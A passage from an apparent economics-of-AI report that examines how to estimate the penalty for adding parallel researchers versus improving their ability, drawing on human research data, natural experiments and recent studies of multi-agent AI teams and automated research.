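A developer needs a value for λ to work out how many extra copies an upgrade is worth. The earlier examples used 0.6 and 0.4 only as illustrations. Economists have tried to measure λ in human research, and the values in use run from about 0.2 to 1.4. The range is wide partly because crowding is hard to distinguish from fishing-out, and partly because a headcount treats all researchers as equally able. If a growing field takes on weaker researchers, progress per researcher falls even if they don't get in each other's way.

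### Separating crowding from fishing-out

In the idea equation, technology grows at the rate δ L^λ / A^β. This rate stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year and technology by a steady 2 percent. Then β must be twice λ, but any value of λ is consistent with these growth rates. The table shows three possible values of λ and what each implies if the number of researchers suddenly doubles and then returns to its usual growth.

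| λ | β | Growth of technology before the doubling | Growth just after it | Eventual gain in technology over the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 percent | 2.3 percent | 41 percent |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 percent | 3.0 percent | 41 percent |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 percent | 4.0 percent | 41 percent |

The first and last results are the same in every row because they depend only on the ratio λ/β, which is r. Only the growth just after the doubling depends on λ itself. To measure λ, an economist therefore needs a sudden change in research effort, because a record of steady growth isn't enough, however long it is.

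Governments and companies spend more on fields that already look promising, so progress may speed up for reasons unrelated to the extra researchers. Economists try to avoid this problem with instrumental variables, which isolate the changes in research effort that have an outside cause, such as a new tax credit. Bloom and colleagues also noted that a sudden doubling of research effort may cause more duplication than a gradual one. If so, λ measured from sudden changes would be too low for ordinary growth.

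AI research has the same problem. One calculation for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 combined the growth of its staff and computing power into a single measure of research input. Input grew at a continuous rate of about 1.15 a year and software efficiency at about 1.1, so r was roughly 0.96. Under the calculation's assumption of steady progress, a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.63 fits as well as a λ of 1.4 with a β of 1.46.

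### Estimates from 0.2 to 1.4

The lowest widely cited figure, around 0.2, is the average from a meta-analysis that pooled economists' published estimates and examined why they differ. At that value, doubling research effort speeds up discovery by 15 percent, and a tenfold speed-up takes 100,000 times the effort.

The average combines studies that use very different methods. Estimates tend to be higher when economists count research workers or use instrumental variables, and lower when they use population to represent research effort or include only rich countries. Some of these patterns suggest that 0.2 is too low. Population is a crude measure of research effort, and random errors in measuring an input usually pull its estimated effect towards zero. A larger research budget may also go partly into higher salaries, which buy no extra research. The meta-analysis also found some evidence of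 publication bias, so published results may not be typical of all the results economists get.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75, which Bloom and colleagues tried as a check on their main results. With this value, doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery by 68 percent. Forecasters of AI progress have mostly guessed between 0.2 and 0.6. Some of these guesses come from comparing one fast thinker with a thousand colleagues, so they partly reflect intuitions about equally able researchers rather than measurements of a historical workforce.

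The average of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use is at the other end. It comes from estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The researchers who made these estimates measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field and compared it with how fast the field's software was becoming more efficient. They had only an average growth rate for efficiency, not a figure for each year, so they used a Bayesian method, which combines the data with prior assumptions about plausible values. With so little data, those assumptions can strongly affect the split between λ and β. The researchers call exponents above 1 unrealistic and say the data are too limited to estimate each exponent well, but they hope the ratio r is more reliable. Their central estimates of r are above 1 in all three fields, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include values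 below 1.

### What a value above one could mean

Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery 2.6 times as fast. This could happen if a larger field shares better software and datasets, or lets people specialise more. But the estimate could also exceed 1 in a field where researchers do crowd each other.

One reason is that effort is measured by counting papers. When two teams make the same discovery, the slower one may never publish, so a count of papers already leaves out some of the duplicated work. Suppose a field doubles its staff but, because of duplication, publications and the pace of discovery both rise by only 50 percent. The pace of discovery then has an exponent of 0.58 on people but 1 on papers.

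A count of one field's papers also leaves out other inputs. Developers of language models have borrowed ideas from computer vision, including residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. They have had far more computing power for experiments every year. If these inputs grow along with the number of papers, the estimate attributes their contribution to the papers.

Rising quality has the same effect. Suppose that average ability changes in proportion to L^κ as a field grows, where κ (kappa) is positive if researchers are getting better and negative if they are getting worse. Substituting this into the equation dA/dt = δ q^θ L^λ A^(1−β) gives

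measured exponent on headcount = λ + θκ

With λ = 0.6 and θ = 1, a κ of 0.8 produces a measured exponent of 1.4. That κ means average quality rises by 74 percent each time the number of researchers doubles, which seems too fast to be the whole explanation. A smaller improvement could still explain part of it, since high salaries and a growing reputation may have drawn very able people into AI from other sciences. For research as a whole, the evidence suggests that average quality has fallen as the number of researchers has grown.

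### When newcomers are less able

Ekerdt and Wu define a researcher as someone who works in science, engineering or a related occupation and whose main activity is research or development. By this definition, the number of American researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. If the people best suited to research were already doing it in 1960, this expansion would have had to draw on weaker candidates.

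Researchers' ability doesn't appear in any official statistics, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. They use a survey of college graduates that asks what people mainly do at work, and extend the results back to 1960 with census data on occupations. They rely on two patterns:

- **A wider spread of earnings.** If a profession takes on less able people while keeping its best ones, the gap between high and low earners grows. Earnings among researchers did become more spread out. In their model, a parallelization penalty would make everyone's work less productive without widening the spread, so the two effects leave different traces.
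- **The earnings of people who switch.** Between 2010 and 2015, people who left research had earned about 8 percent less than those who stayed. Graduates who moved into research from other work had earned about 20 percent more than the graduates they left behind. Ekerdt and Wu assume that people who switch are close to the borderline between the two kinds of work. On that assumption, a borderline researcher is less able than an average one.

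Ekerdt and Wu fitted their model to both patterns and estimated, in the 2024 version of the paper, that researchers' average ability fell by 48.9 percent between 1960 and 2017. In the supplement to the 2026 version, they put the fall at 52.6 percent between 1960 and 2021. Most of the fall comes from the growth of college education. In the 2024 version's data, the share of workers with a college education rose from about 10 to 37 percent. The choice between research and other graduate jobs slightly raised researchers' average ability, because a shrinking share of graduates went into research.

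Other evidence supports this. Ekerdt and Wu compare aptitude scores from two surveys of young Americans, which began in 1979 and 1997. Between the two, scores fell and became more varied among those who went into science and engineering, but not among other workers. They also cite a Danish study in which the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after Denmark expanded its PhD programmes.

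Patents provide a third check. American inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s earned about 43 percent fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s. The comparison adjusts for the year each patent was granted, so crowding that affected all inventors equally in a given year could not explain the gap. The gap could still reflect crowding that hurts newcomers most, or differences in experience. Ekerdt and Wu also mention that new inventors may have more to learn before they can contribute.

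The estimated fall in ability rests on the strong assumption that the whole increase in the spread of earnings among graduates came from changes in who went to college and into research. Some of the increase may have had other causes, such as employers paying more for the same differences in ability. A rough calculation from the sensitivity figures in the supplement suggests that if the increase due to selection was 10 percent smaller than assumed, the estimated fall would be about 47 percent instead of 53. If half of the increase had another cause, the fall could be much smaller. Ekerdt and Wu defend their estimate by noting that it implies selection into college similar in strength to what other economists have found by other methods.

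### How much of the penalty could be falling quality

If a field's headcount rises sixfold while average ability halves, total ability only triples. With no penalty, and progress proportional to total ability, the pace of discovery would also triple. An economist who looked only at headcount would see three times the progress from six times as many researchers, and would estimate λ at 0.61. A decline in average ability alone could therefore produce a value close to those that forecasters treat as a penalty for adding researchers.

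The same round numbers give a κ of −0.39, which can be used to correct other estimates. The table shows how this correction changes the value of a tenfold gain in capability if quality is exempt from the penalty (θ = 1).

| Exponent measured from headcount | λ for equally able researchers | Copies a tenfold better researcher is worth, before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
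| 0.2 | 0.59 | 100,000 | 51 |
| 0.4 | 0.79 | 316 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 46 | 10 |

AI copies do not bring this kind of decline, because the thousandth copy of a system is exactly as able as the first. If a forecaster takes λ from a historical headcount and applies it to copies, the result may include a discount for falling quality that copies don't suffer. Removing it makes extra copies more useful, so the advantage of better researchers over more researchers shrinks. In the last row it almost disappears, though better researchers are no worse than before. (Copies have problems of their own, such as shared blind spots, which a correction for human quality doesn't cover.)

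The correction is probably too large for most published estimates of λ, because many of them compare countries or industries over shorter periods, when the quality of researchers may have changed less. The correction also doesn't apply to guesses that forecasters made by imagining researchers of equal ability. Measuring research effort by spending doesn't solve the problem, because the spending is divided by average pay, which falls along with average ability.

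Ekerdt and Wu also treat falling quality as separate from λ because it doesn't continue indefinitely. A true parallelization penalty depends on the number of researchers, so it keeps growing as the population grows. Average ability falls only while researchers' share of the workforce is rising. Once that share stopped rising, a λ that included falling quality would overstate the penalty even for human research.

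Economists may instead have attributed the decline to fishing-out, which is how Ekerdt and Wu present it. With λ set to 1 and productivity across the economy growing at 1.5 percent a year, allowing for the fall in ability lowers β from about 1.72 to 0.93. This raises r from 0.58 to 1.08, past the threshold of 1 that separates slowing from accelerating progress in the simplest model of automated research. The result is for the American economy, and nobody has made a comparable estimate of researchers' ability in AI software, but it shows that ignoring ability can bias r as well as λ.

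None of this shows the value of θ. The more recent version of Ekerdt and Wu's model raises total ability to the power λ, so it assumes that the penalty applies to quality. The earnings data show how quality changed as the workforce grew, but because the two changed together, the pace of discovery depends only on λ + θκ. A measured exponent of 0.6 is equally consistent with a λ of 0.99 and a θ of 1, or with a λ of 0.79 and a θ of 0.5.

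### Soviet mathematicians in America

The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a natural experiment on whether very able researchers crowd each other as ordinary ones do. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30 percent of them settled in the United States, according to a summary by the NBER, an American economic research organisation. The summary describes the newcomers as renowned.

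In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran measured the effect using records of mathematicians' publications, citations and employers. The émigrés' work overlapped much more with some Americans' research than with others', so Borjas and Doran could compare American mathematicians who faced many new competitors after 1992 with those who faced few. Changes that affected all of American mathematics would largely cancel out in this comparison.

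The Americans whose work overlapped most with the émigrés' became less productive. They were more likely to move to lower-quality institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write what Borjas and Doran call "home run" papers. The total output of the Americans already in the field shrank. The émigrés' own work made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés greatly increased the total amount of mathematics produced.

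The newcomers displaced others despite their ability. If total output hardly grew while very able people joined the field, the measured exponent on the number of researchers would be close to zero, even lower than the average in the meta-analysis. Duplicated work is only one possible cause of such a low exponent.

American universities had a limited number of research posts. If a department with ten posts gives three to émigrés, three Americans have to work elsewhere, perhaps with heavier teaching loads, and they publish less. The department still has ten mathematicians, but American output falls even if no two people work on the same theorem. Journals also had limited pages, so a paper by an émigré could displace one by an American. The losses varied between countries, and Borjas and Doran attribute this partly to how closely each country was connected to the world market for mathematical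 publications. We would expect this if competition for journal space mattered.

With the number of posts fixed, some departments replaced one mathematician with a better one, so the episode also resembles an increase in quality more than an increase in numbers. Taken at face value, the small change in total output would then suggest that θ is low as well. But if journals print the same number of papers each year, better mathematicians can only improve the papers, not increase their number. Citations would reveal some of the improvement, though mathematicians partly compete for those too, because authors cite a limited number of earlier papers.

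New copies of an AI system need computing power, though not university posts or journal space. If the total computing power is fixed, one copy's experiments can displace another's. The mathematicians' experience is relevant to that kind of competition, but it provides little evidence about how often able researchers independently make the same discovery.

### When a star scientist dies

The second natural experiment removes an exceptional researcher instead of adding one. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studies what happens to a life-science field when a leading scientist dies early. The death is usually unrelated to how promising the field is, which makes it a better test than a star's decision to move or retire.

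The 2015 working paper by Azoulay and colleagues, which covers the deaths of 452 star scientists, found that a star's collaborators published far fewer articles in the field after the death. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more on average. Their additional articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and many of the authors were new to the field.

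Stars therefore seem to discourage some good work by other people while making their own collaborators more productive. The 8.6 percent covers only articles by non-collaborators, so it doesn't show that a field makes more progress without its star. Finding out whether the star's overall contribution was positive would require comparing the newcomers' gain with the loss of the star's own work and the collaborators' decline, all weighted by importance.

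Newcomers who entered a field after a star scientist's death drew on a different body of earlier science. This suggests that stars had not crowded others out simply by making discoveries first. If they had, others would have finished the same research after the stars died. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader was alive. They also find intellectual, social and resource barriers to entry, and outsiders moved mainly into fields that were less hostile to unfamiliar ideas.

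This kind of influence depends on a star being more eminent than others in the field. If everyone became twice as good, their relative positions would stay the same, and the star would have no more power to keep outsiders away than before. A uniform improvement could therefore avoid this source of crowding. The same applies when an AI developer replaces every copy of one model with a better one. Gatekeeping could still arise if the developer let a single copy decide which ideas the rest pursued, but that would result from how the developer organised the copies.

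### The comparison missing from human research

In both natural experiments, researchers' ability changed along with other things. The Soviet mathematicians brought greater ability, more people and stronger competition for jobs. A star's death removes one researcher, lowers the field's average ability and changes who has influence over it. Economists can't tell from either event what would have happened if the same number of people had all become better at research.

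The ideal dataset would record a whole research workforce becoming more able while its size, equipment and budget stayed the same, but no such human dataset exists. Better education works slowly, and in the United States it came with a large increase in the number of researchers. Hiring a few exceptional people improves only part of a workforce. A new instrument or computer program can help everyone at once, but it also changes which experiments are possible and may attract more people to the field.

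Even if everyone's ability suddenly improved, economists would still need to measure solo and joint output separately, and they couldn't measure the field's progress by counting papers, because journals limit how many they publish. AI developers can come much closer to running this experiment, because they can replace the model behind a fixed number of agents and keep everything else the same.

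## Evidence from AI agents: more copies compared with a better model

An AI developer can give a task to increasing numbers of copies of one model, then give the same task to a better model without increasing the number of copies. The method comes from earlier work on repeated sampling, in which a model answers one question many times and a program picks the most common answer. Sampling more answers tends to raise scores on short, self-contained questions. Results have been far more mixed on tasks that, like research, involve many steps that depend on each other.

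### Varying the team and the model on the same tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) varied both the number of copies and the model in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In the first the agents never communicated, in the second they debated, in the third they reported to a coordinator, and in the fourth they debated and reported to a coordinator. This gave 260 combinations of model, team and task.

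Better models performed better regardless of how the agents worked together. In a regression, a model one standard deviation higher on a general index of capability completed about 13 percentage points more of its tasks. Increasing the logarithm of the number of agents by one standard deviation added 4 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −7 to +16 points, which is consistent with no effect or with one as large as that of capability. The regression covers only teams of at most four agents.

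On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, but the results varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 percent | +81 percent | +57 percent |
| Web research | 32 percent | +9 percent | −35 percent |
| Office work | 63 percent | +6 percent | −11 percent |
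| Command-line tasks | 34 percent | +2 percent | −19 percent |
| Software repair | 52 percent | −2 percent | −15 percent |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57 percent | −39 percent | −70 percent |

A financial question is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the companies' official filings and a third works out the effect on operations. In the crafting game, one agent could make an object in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A team split these steps into separate jobs, and one agent checked an inventory that all of them could already see.

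Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total amount of thinking as a single agent, an average of 4,800 tokens (pieces of words) per trial. Each agent in a team of four therefore did about a quarter as much thinking as the single agent, which makes this a harder test than adding copies. If the penalty applies to the number of agents but not to how much each one thinks, the idea equation with λ = 0.6 predicts that such a team would work at 4^0.6/4, or 57 percent, of a single agent's pace. Most teams did better than that. But the study measured success rates on short tasks, not the pace of discovery, so it doesn't provide a value for λ or θ.

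It does suggest that λ can change when the model improves. When a single agent already completed more than about 45 percent of its tasks, adding agents tended to lower the success rate, because the team had fewer failures to correct and still had to coordinate. Kim and colleagues also ran teams of up to nine agents with two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Flash as a single agent, but its debating teams did best with fewer agents. A developer could give the better model harder tasks, where a team might again be useful.

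Another test, on web research, included teams that mixed strong and weak models. For all three companies' models, teams with a coordinator did better when the strong model did the research than when it coordinated weaker agents. Upgrading the coordinator alone may therefore give a developer only a small part of the gain from upgrading every copy.

### How the task sets the gain from extra agents

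In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents a programming project with 20 parts, such as a library of mathematical functions. They varied how many parts could not be started until others were finished. All agents in a team used the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

Amdahl's law gives the largest possible speed-up for each version of the project. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, shows the λ at which five agents would have that speed-up over one.

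| Version of the project | Share of the work that can run in parallel | Most that five agents can speed it up | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 90 percent | 3.6 times | 0.79 |
| Mixed | 50 percent | 1.7 times | 0.32 |
| Highly serial | 20 percent | 1.2 times | 0.11 |

The rows in the table differ only in which parts have to wait, yet the range of λ across them is almost as wide as the range that forecasters dispute. A forecaster who took λ from one kind of AI task could therefore be far off for another.

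When Mieczkowski and colleagues assigned the parts in advance, highly parallel projects gained the most and highly serial ones gained almost nothing, as predicted. Across all runs, the median speed-up was 1.36. When the agents had to divide the work themselves, the median fell to 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent working alone. Agents overwrote each other's files, or started on a function before a teammate had finished the functions it depended on. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. However, self-organising teams lost less time waiting for a slow member, because a faster agent could pick up unfinished work.

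Extra agents also increased token use. On highly serial projects with assigned parts, teams on average used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished 1.13 times as fast. In larger self-organising teams, token use rose with the number of agents, but speed did not. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software development, where tokens per agent fell until teams had about eight agents and then rose.

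Each speed-up in Mieczkowski and colleagues' study compares a team to a single agent running the same model, so it doesn't measure the gain from a better model. But some models worked better in teams than others. On highly parallel projects, teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall from Amdahl's limit, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly below it.

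An upgrade could therefore raise λ as well as each copy's ability. With 100 copies, an increase in λ from 0.5 to 0.6 makes progress 58 percent faster even if no copy does more on its own. Attributing this gain to capability alone would give a θ that is too high for smaller teams. Better coordination software can have the same effect as a better model. In a simulation described in *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026), two designs used the same underlying model, but going from 100 to 500 agents raised a realism score by 0.2 points under one and 2.4 points under the other.

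### Agents that do research

Those tasks had known answers or fixed specifications. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) came closer to research. It let AI laboratories, each a group of agents, upload reports to a shared server and build on the reports they found there. In one experiment, the laboratories looked for better ways to get a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve mathematics problems.

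*XScientist* (2026), a later paper on automated research, reports that a single laboratory wrote 40 papers and raised the model's score from 70.2 to 78.2 percent. Three laboratories working in parallel, with 40 papers each, reached 79.8 percent. Tripling the research effort therefore increased the gain from 8 points to 9.6, which would correspond to a λ of about 0.17.

That figure is probably too low, because the three laboratories made their later gains from a higher starting point, where improvements may be harder to find. The evidence is also weak, because the whole difference is eight correct answers on a test of 500 questions, and both scores are the best the laboratories reached.

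In a much larger trial, 35 human laboratories ran AI agents that researched many topics over 12 weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, shared them on one server and reviewed each other's work. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues described the trial in a preprint, which Maier (2026) summarises in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared the 125 main agent studies on it with 166 human papers accepted at major conferences. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20 percent of the agent studies. Seventy-six percent of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11 percent of the agent studies. Most agent studies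 only diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves.

At these rates, agents would need to write about 750 studies to introduce as many new things as the 166 human papers, even if no two agents introduced the same thing. This comparison is unfair to the agents because conferences had already rejected the weaker human papers. In a separate comparison with ordinary preprints, the agents scored only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale and about two points higher for experimental rigour. Two AI models did the scoring without seeing who wrote each paper.

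Chains of citations between the agents' studies were no deeper than chance would produce, even though sharing results should have helped the agents avoid repetition and build on each other's work. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring, much as Nakajima's searchers do when they all open the same box.

The trial grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35, but this growth doesn't isolate the effect of adding laboratories either, because the first one had a structured process for replicating results. Its papers account for the agents' entire advantage over the human preprints in the overall scores. Most of the agents ran on Claude models, and they were never all switched to a better model during the trial, so the results can't show whether the shortage of new ideas would persist after an upgrade.

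The agents were more useful as checkers, provided they could run programs. Referees that read only a paper's text often repeated an objection after the author had dealt with it. When a guest editor turned major criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data, the results overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. Adding copies is likely to help more when a computer can check which of their results are correct.

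### Known proofs and open problems

Formal mathematics offers this kind of check for every step. In October 2026, Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles totaling some 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to translate the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step.

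The task suits a large team unusually well. Before the agents began, Axiom gave them a blueprint drawn from the published work. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project's online map by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, divides the proof into about 100 milestones. Once the agents have the exact statement of a theorem, one can prove it while another uses it in a later proof, so work that mathematicians did in order over decades can proceed in parallel. Lean also rejects faulty proofs automatically, so a team doesn't need someone to read everything its members produce.

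Besides translating, the agents had to work with the staff to resolve 34 notable departures from the published record, including a problem in the argument for one major theorem. The work also produced a new result in group theory, but the mathematicians had already found the overall proof strategy. The same approach worked again within weeks, when Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026), a computer-checked version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

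Nobody had such a route for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. The problem had been open for about 90 years when OpenAI solved it in September 2026. The proof shows that a smooth flow can develop, in finite time, a singularity, which is a point where the equations stop working. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal model that OpenAI called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its newest public model at the time.

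The two achievements suggest that dozens of copies can finish a problem in weeks if it comes with a plan and a way to check each part, but that a developer may first need a better model if the problem requires a new idea. This fits the ability thresholds described earlier.

But OpenAI used far more agents than Axiom did. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the number at 10,000 over 88 hours. The two projects also differed in the model, the problem, the software and the amount of human direction. Companies are more likely to announce successes than failures, so their announcements are weak evidence of how often either approach works.

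Two more runs would separate the effects. One would give 10,000 copies of GPT-6 Astra the same 88 hours. If they made no headway, capability was necessary. The other would give the problem to a single copy of the internal model. If the problem divides as the idea equation assumes, that copy would need 23 days at λ = 0.2 and about two and a half years at λ = 0.6, so even this one run would say a good deal about the penalty. (It would be a single observation, and luck matters a great deal in the search for a proof.)

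Training data also complicates the comparison. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether drafts he had entered into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have helped train the model. OpenAI did not explicitly rule out that usage data had improved its models in general. If a newer model's training data includes more about a particular problem, the model will look more capable on that problem than it is on others.

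### The sceptical case about swarms

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) uses the evidence on AI teams to argue against expecting an intelligence explosion from more copies alone. He distinguishes speed from intelligence. More agents can solve many problems sooner, but he finds that the gains in solving harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He also finds that the gains assumed in models of self-improving AI are far larger than the measured ones, even at 100 agents, and that the gap grows to several orders of magnitude at a billion agents.

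Naam also reports that OpenAI's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the extra tokens are treated as extra AI work, the exponent on that work is about 0.1. This exponent isn't λ, because experiments also need computing power and human attention, and a researcher may use tokens for other things. But it illustrates his broader point that a huge increase in AI activity can produce a small increase in research.

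Naam's argument favours improving capability over adding copies. At λ = 0.1 and with no penalty on quality, a tenfold gain in capability would have the same effect as a ten-billion-fold increase in copies. But Naam doubts that capability gains will sustain an intelligence explosion either. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to keep itself going.

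Noah Smith, who published both essays on his blog, replies that the argument about swarms may not matter much, because the underlying models are still improving impressively fast with or without swarms. In the idea equation, q can keep rising even if increasing L no longer helps.

A second answer is that the parallelization penalty concerns only speed, which Naam distinguishes from intelligence. A test of hard problems doesn't measure speed, because it gives no credit for finishing early. Suppose 100 copies solve a set of moderately difficult research problems 20 times as fast as one copy but solve no more of the hardest ones. Then λ would be 0.65, but their score on a test of the hardest problems would be no higher than one copy's. Whether that speed is enough depends on how much progress can come from problems the model can already solve. If most of the remaining progress requires harder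 ideas, Naam's measure is more relevant.

The measured curves also depend on how developers currently organise their agents. Mieczkowski and colleagues made the median team faster than one agent, instead of slower, just by assigning the work in advance. Naam accepts that breakthroughs in dividing up problems would change his conclusion, though he suspects the structure of machine-learning problems may limit them. He also says there is less experimental data than he would like, and promises to revise his view as more arrives.

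### An experiment with two arms

Trammell says that the limits on parallel AI research have "barely been studied" and proposes a direct test. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure each group's progress over a fixed period. They could then see at what group size extra agents begin mainly to duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that size changes.

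This gives λ for copies of one model. To find θ, the experiment needs a second arm in which the number of agents stays the same and a stronger model replaces the old one. Suppose ten copies of the old model take 30 days to reach a target, and one copy of the new model does twice as much alone as one copy of the old. The table shows what the two arms would find if λ is 0.6. (The numbers are illustrative.)

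| Team | Days to reach the target |
|---|---|
| 10 copies of the old model | 30 |
| 20 copies of the old model | 19.8 |
| 10 copies of the new model, if the full penalty applies to quality | 19.8 |
| 10 copies of the new model, if no penalty applies | 15 |

A result of 17 days would mean a θ of 0.82. Chance could easily produce a difference of a few days, so the researchers would need to repeat each run several times or compare models that differ more in ability. If the better model were ten times as good when working alone, the two predictions would be 7.5 days and 3 days.

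The researchers would also need solo runs of each model, which could be slow. At λ = 0.6, a single copy of the old model would need about 119 days to reach the same target, so they might choose an easier target for the solo runs. The solo ratio could then be wrong for the harder work the teams do later.

Measuring how long each team takes to reach a fixed target also deals with a problem Trammell raises, that of separating the penalty for numbers from fishing-out. If every team has the same amount of time, the larger ones get further and spend more of that time on harder improvements. For example, suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.8 and the first team doubles training efficiency in the time allowed. A team of twice the size would achieve 1.36 doublings, and comparing the two totals would give an estimate of 0.44 for λ. But the larger team would reach the first doubling in 66 percent of the time, which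 gives the correct value of 0.6. An experiment with a fixed period can still work if the researchers record when each team passes each level of efficiency.

Both arms should have the same computers for running experiments. The new model should also produce tokens at the same rate as the old one, since otherwise greater speed would look like greater capability. Another drawback of NanoGPT as a test problem is that people have published many ways to train it faster, and a newer model may have seen more of them in its training data. The researchers could use a less familiar training problem, or choose two models whose training data ends on the same date.

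Several published experiments cover parts of this design. Kim and colleagues used benchmark tasks and a fixed budget for thinking, and Schmidgall and Moor's comparison did not include a stronger model.

In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) used a problem very close to the one Trammell suggests, improving the training of a small GPT model. They compared a self-organising team of agents with Autoresearch, a simpler automated research program. According to a summary by Scripps AI Enablement, the team started from an already well-optimised version and found seven improvements in 93 experiments, while Autoresearch found none in 100.

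The systems ran nearly the same number of experiments, so the difference comes from how they chose and organised them. An experiment comparing more copies with a better model would therefore have to give both arms the same coordinating software. A further run could let each team reorganise itself, because a better model may find a better way to divide the work.

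## How forecasts convert capability into extra copies

Until someone runs a comparison like this with both more copies and a better model, forecasters have to assume how many copies an upgrade is worth. Forethought points out that researchers can measure efficiency by the computing power a system needs to reach a fixed standard, but that it is much harder to measure how much progress turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT. Most estimates therefore track training efficiency. A developer can use a gain in training efficiency to train the same model with less computing power, or to train a better model with the same amount. The second option may not change the number of copies at all, so a forecaster has to convert the improvement in the model into an equivalent number of extra copies.

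### Two doublings of copies for each doubling of efficiency

Davidson and Houlden measure all software progress in copies of an AI system. They say software has doubled when the same computers can run twice as many copies. A gain in capability or thinking speed also counts as one doubling if it speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would. This definition leaves open whether the parallelization penalty applies to capability.

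Davidson and Houlden treat a more capable model as equivalent to extra copies of the old one. They estimate that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings of copies, so one copy of the new model counts as about four copies of the old one.

Greater output accounts for 1.5 of the two doublings. A model trained with twice as much effective compute is more capable, and it produces an estimated 2.8 times as much for each unit of computing power used to run it. The remaining half doubling comes from needing less computing power to run the model. With unchanged algorithms, a developer that doubled its training compute would usually make the model about 1.4 times as large and train it on about 1.4 times as much data, a balance that DeepMind researchers recommended in 2022. The larger model would need about 1.4 times as much computing power to run. A better algorithm can reach the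 same performance without the extra size, which avoids that increase.

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 copies of a model, then doubles its training efficiency and trains a new model with the same amount of compute. The new model is no larger than the old one, so the laboratory can still run 1,000 copies. In Davidson and Houlden's accounting, these 1,000 new copies do the work of 4,000 old ones.

The half doubling is an approximation for improvements that get the same performance from a smaller model. Davidson and Houlden note that many other improvements speed up running a model about as much as training it. For those, the saving could be up to a full doubling.

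They base the total on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7 doublings of copies, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. They give the experiments more weight and settle on 2. Without the half doubling for more efficient running, the two estimates are 1.2 and 2. Davidson gave a similar range in earlier online comments, where he estimated that each doubling of training compute doubles output per unit of running compute one to two times. The choice of figure matters more for larger gains. A tenfold gain in training efficiency is worth 50 copies at 1.7 doublings, 100 at 2 and 316 at 2.5.

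Neither kind of evidence comes from teams of researchers. Experiments can show how much of the computing power used to run a model can be replaced by extra training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) found such a trade-off in AI systems that play a board game, but the extra computing power there gives one player more thought per move rather than adding players. Productivity studies compare the output of people who differ in ability, and that output is closer to what one researcher produces alone than to the pace of a whole field.

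### Where the penalty enters

Davidson and Houlden's simulation puts the two-input formula for thinking and experiments into the idea equation (leaving out constants):

dA/dt = (A^α C^(1−α))^λ A^(1−β)

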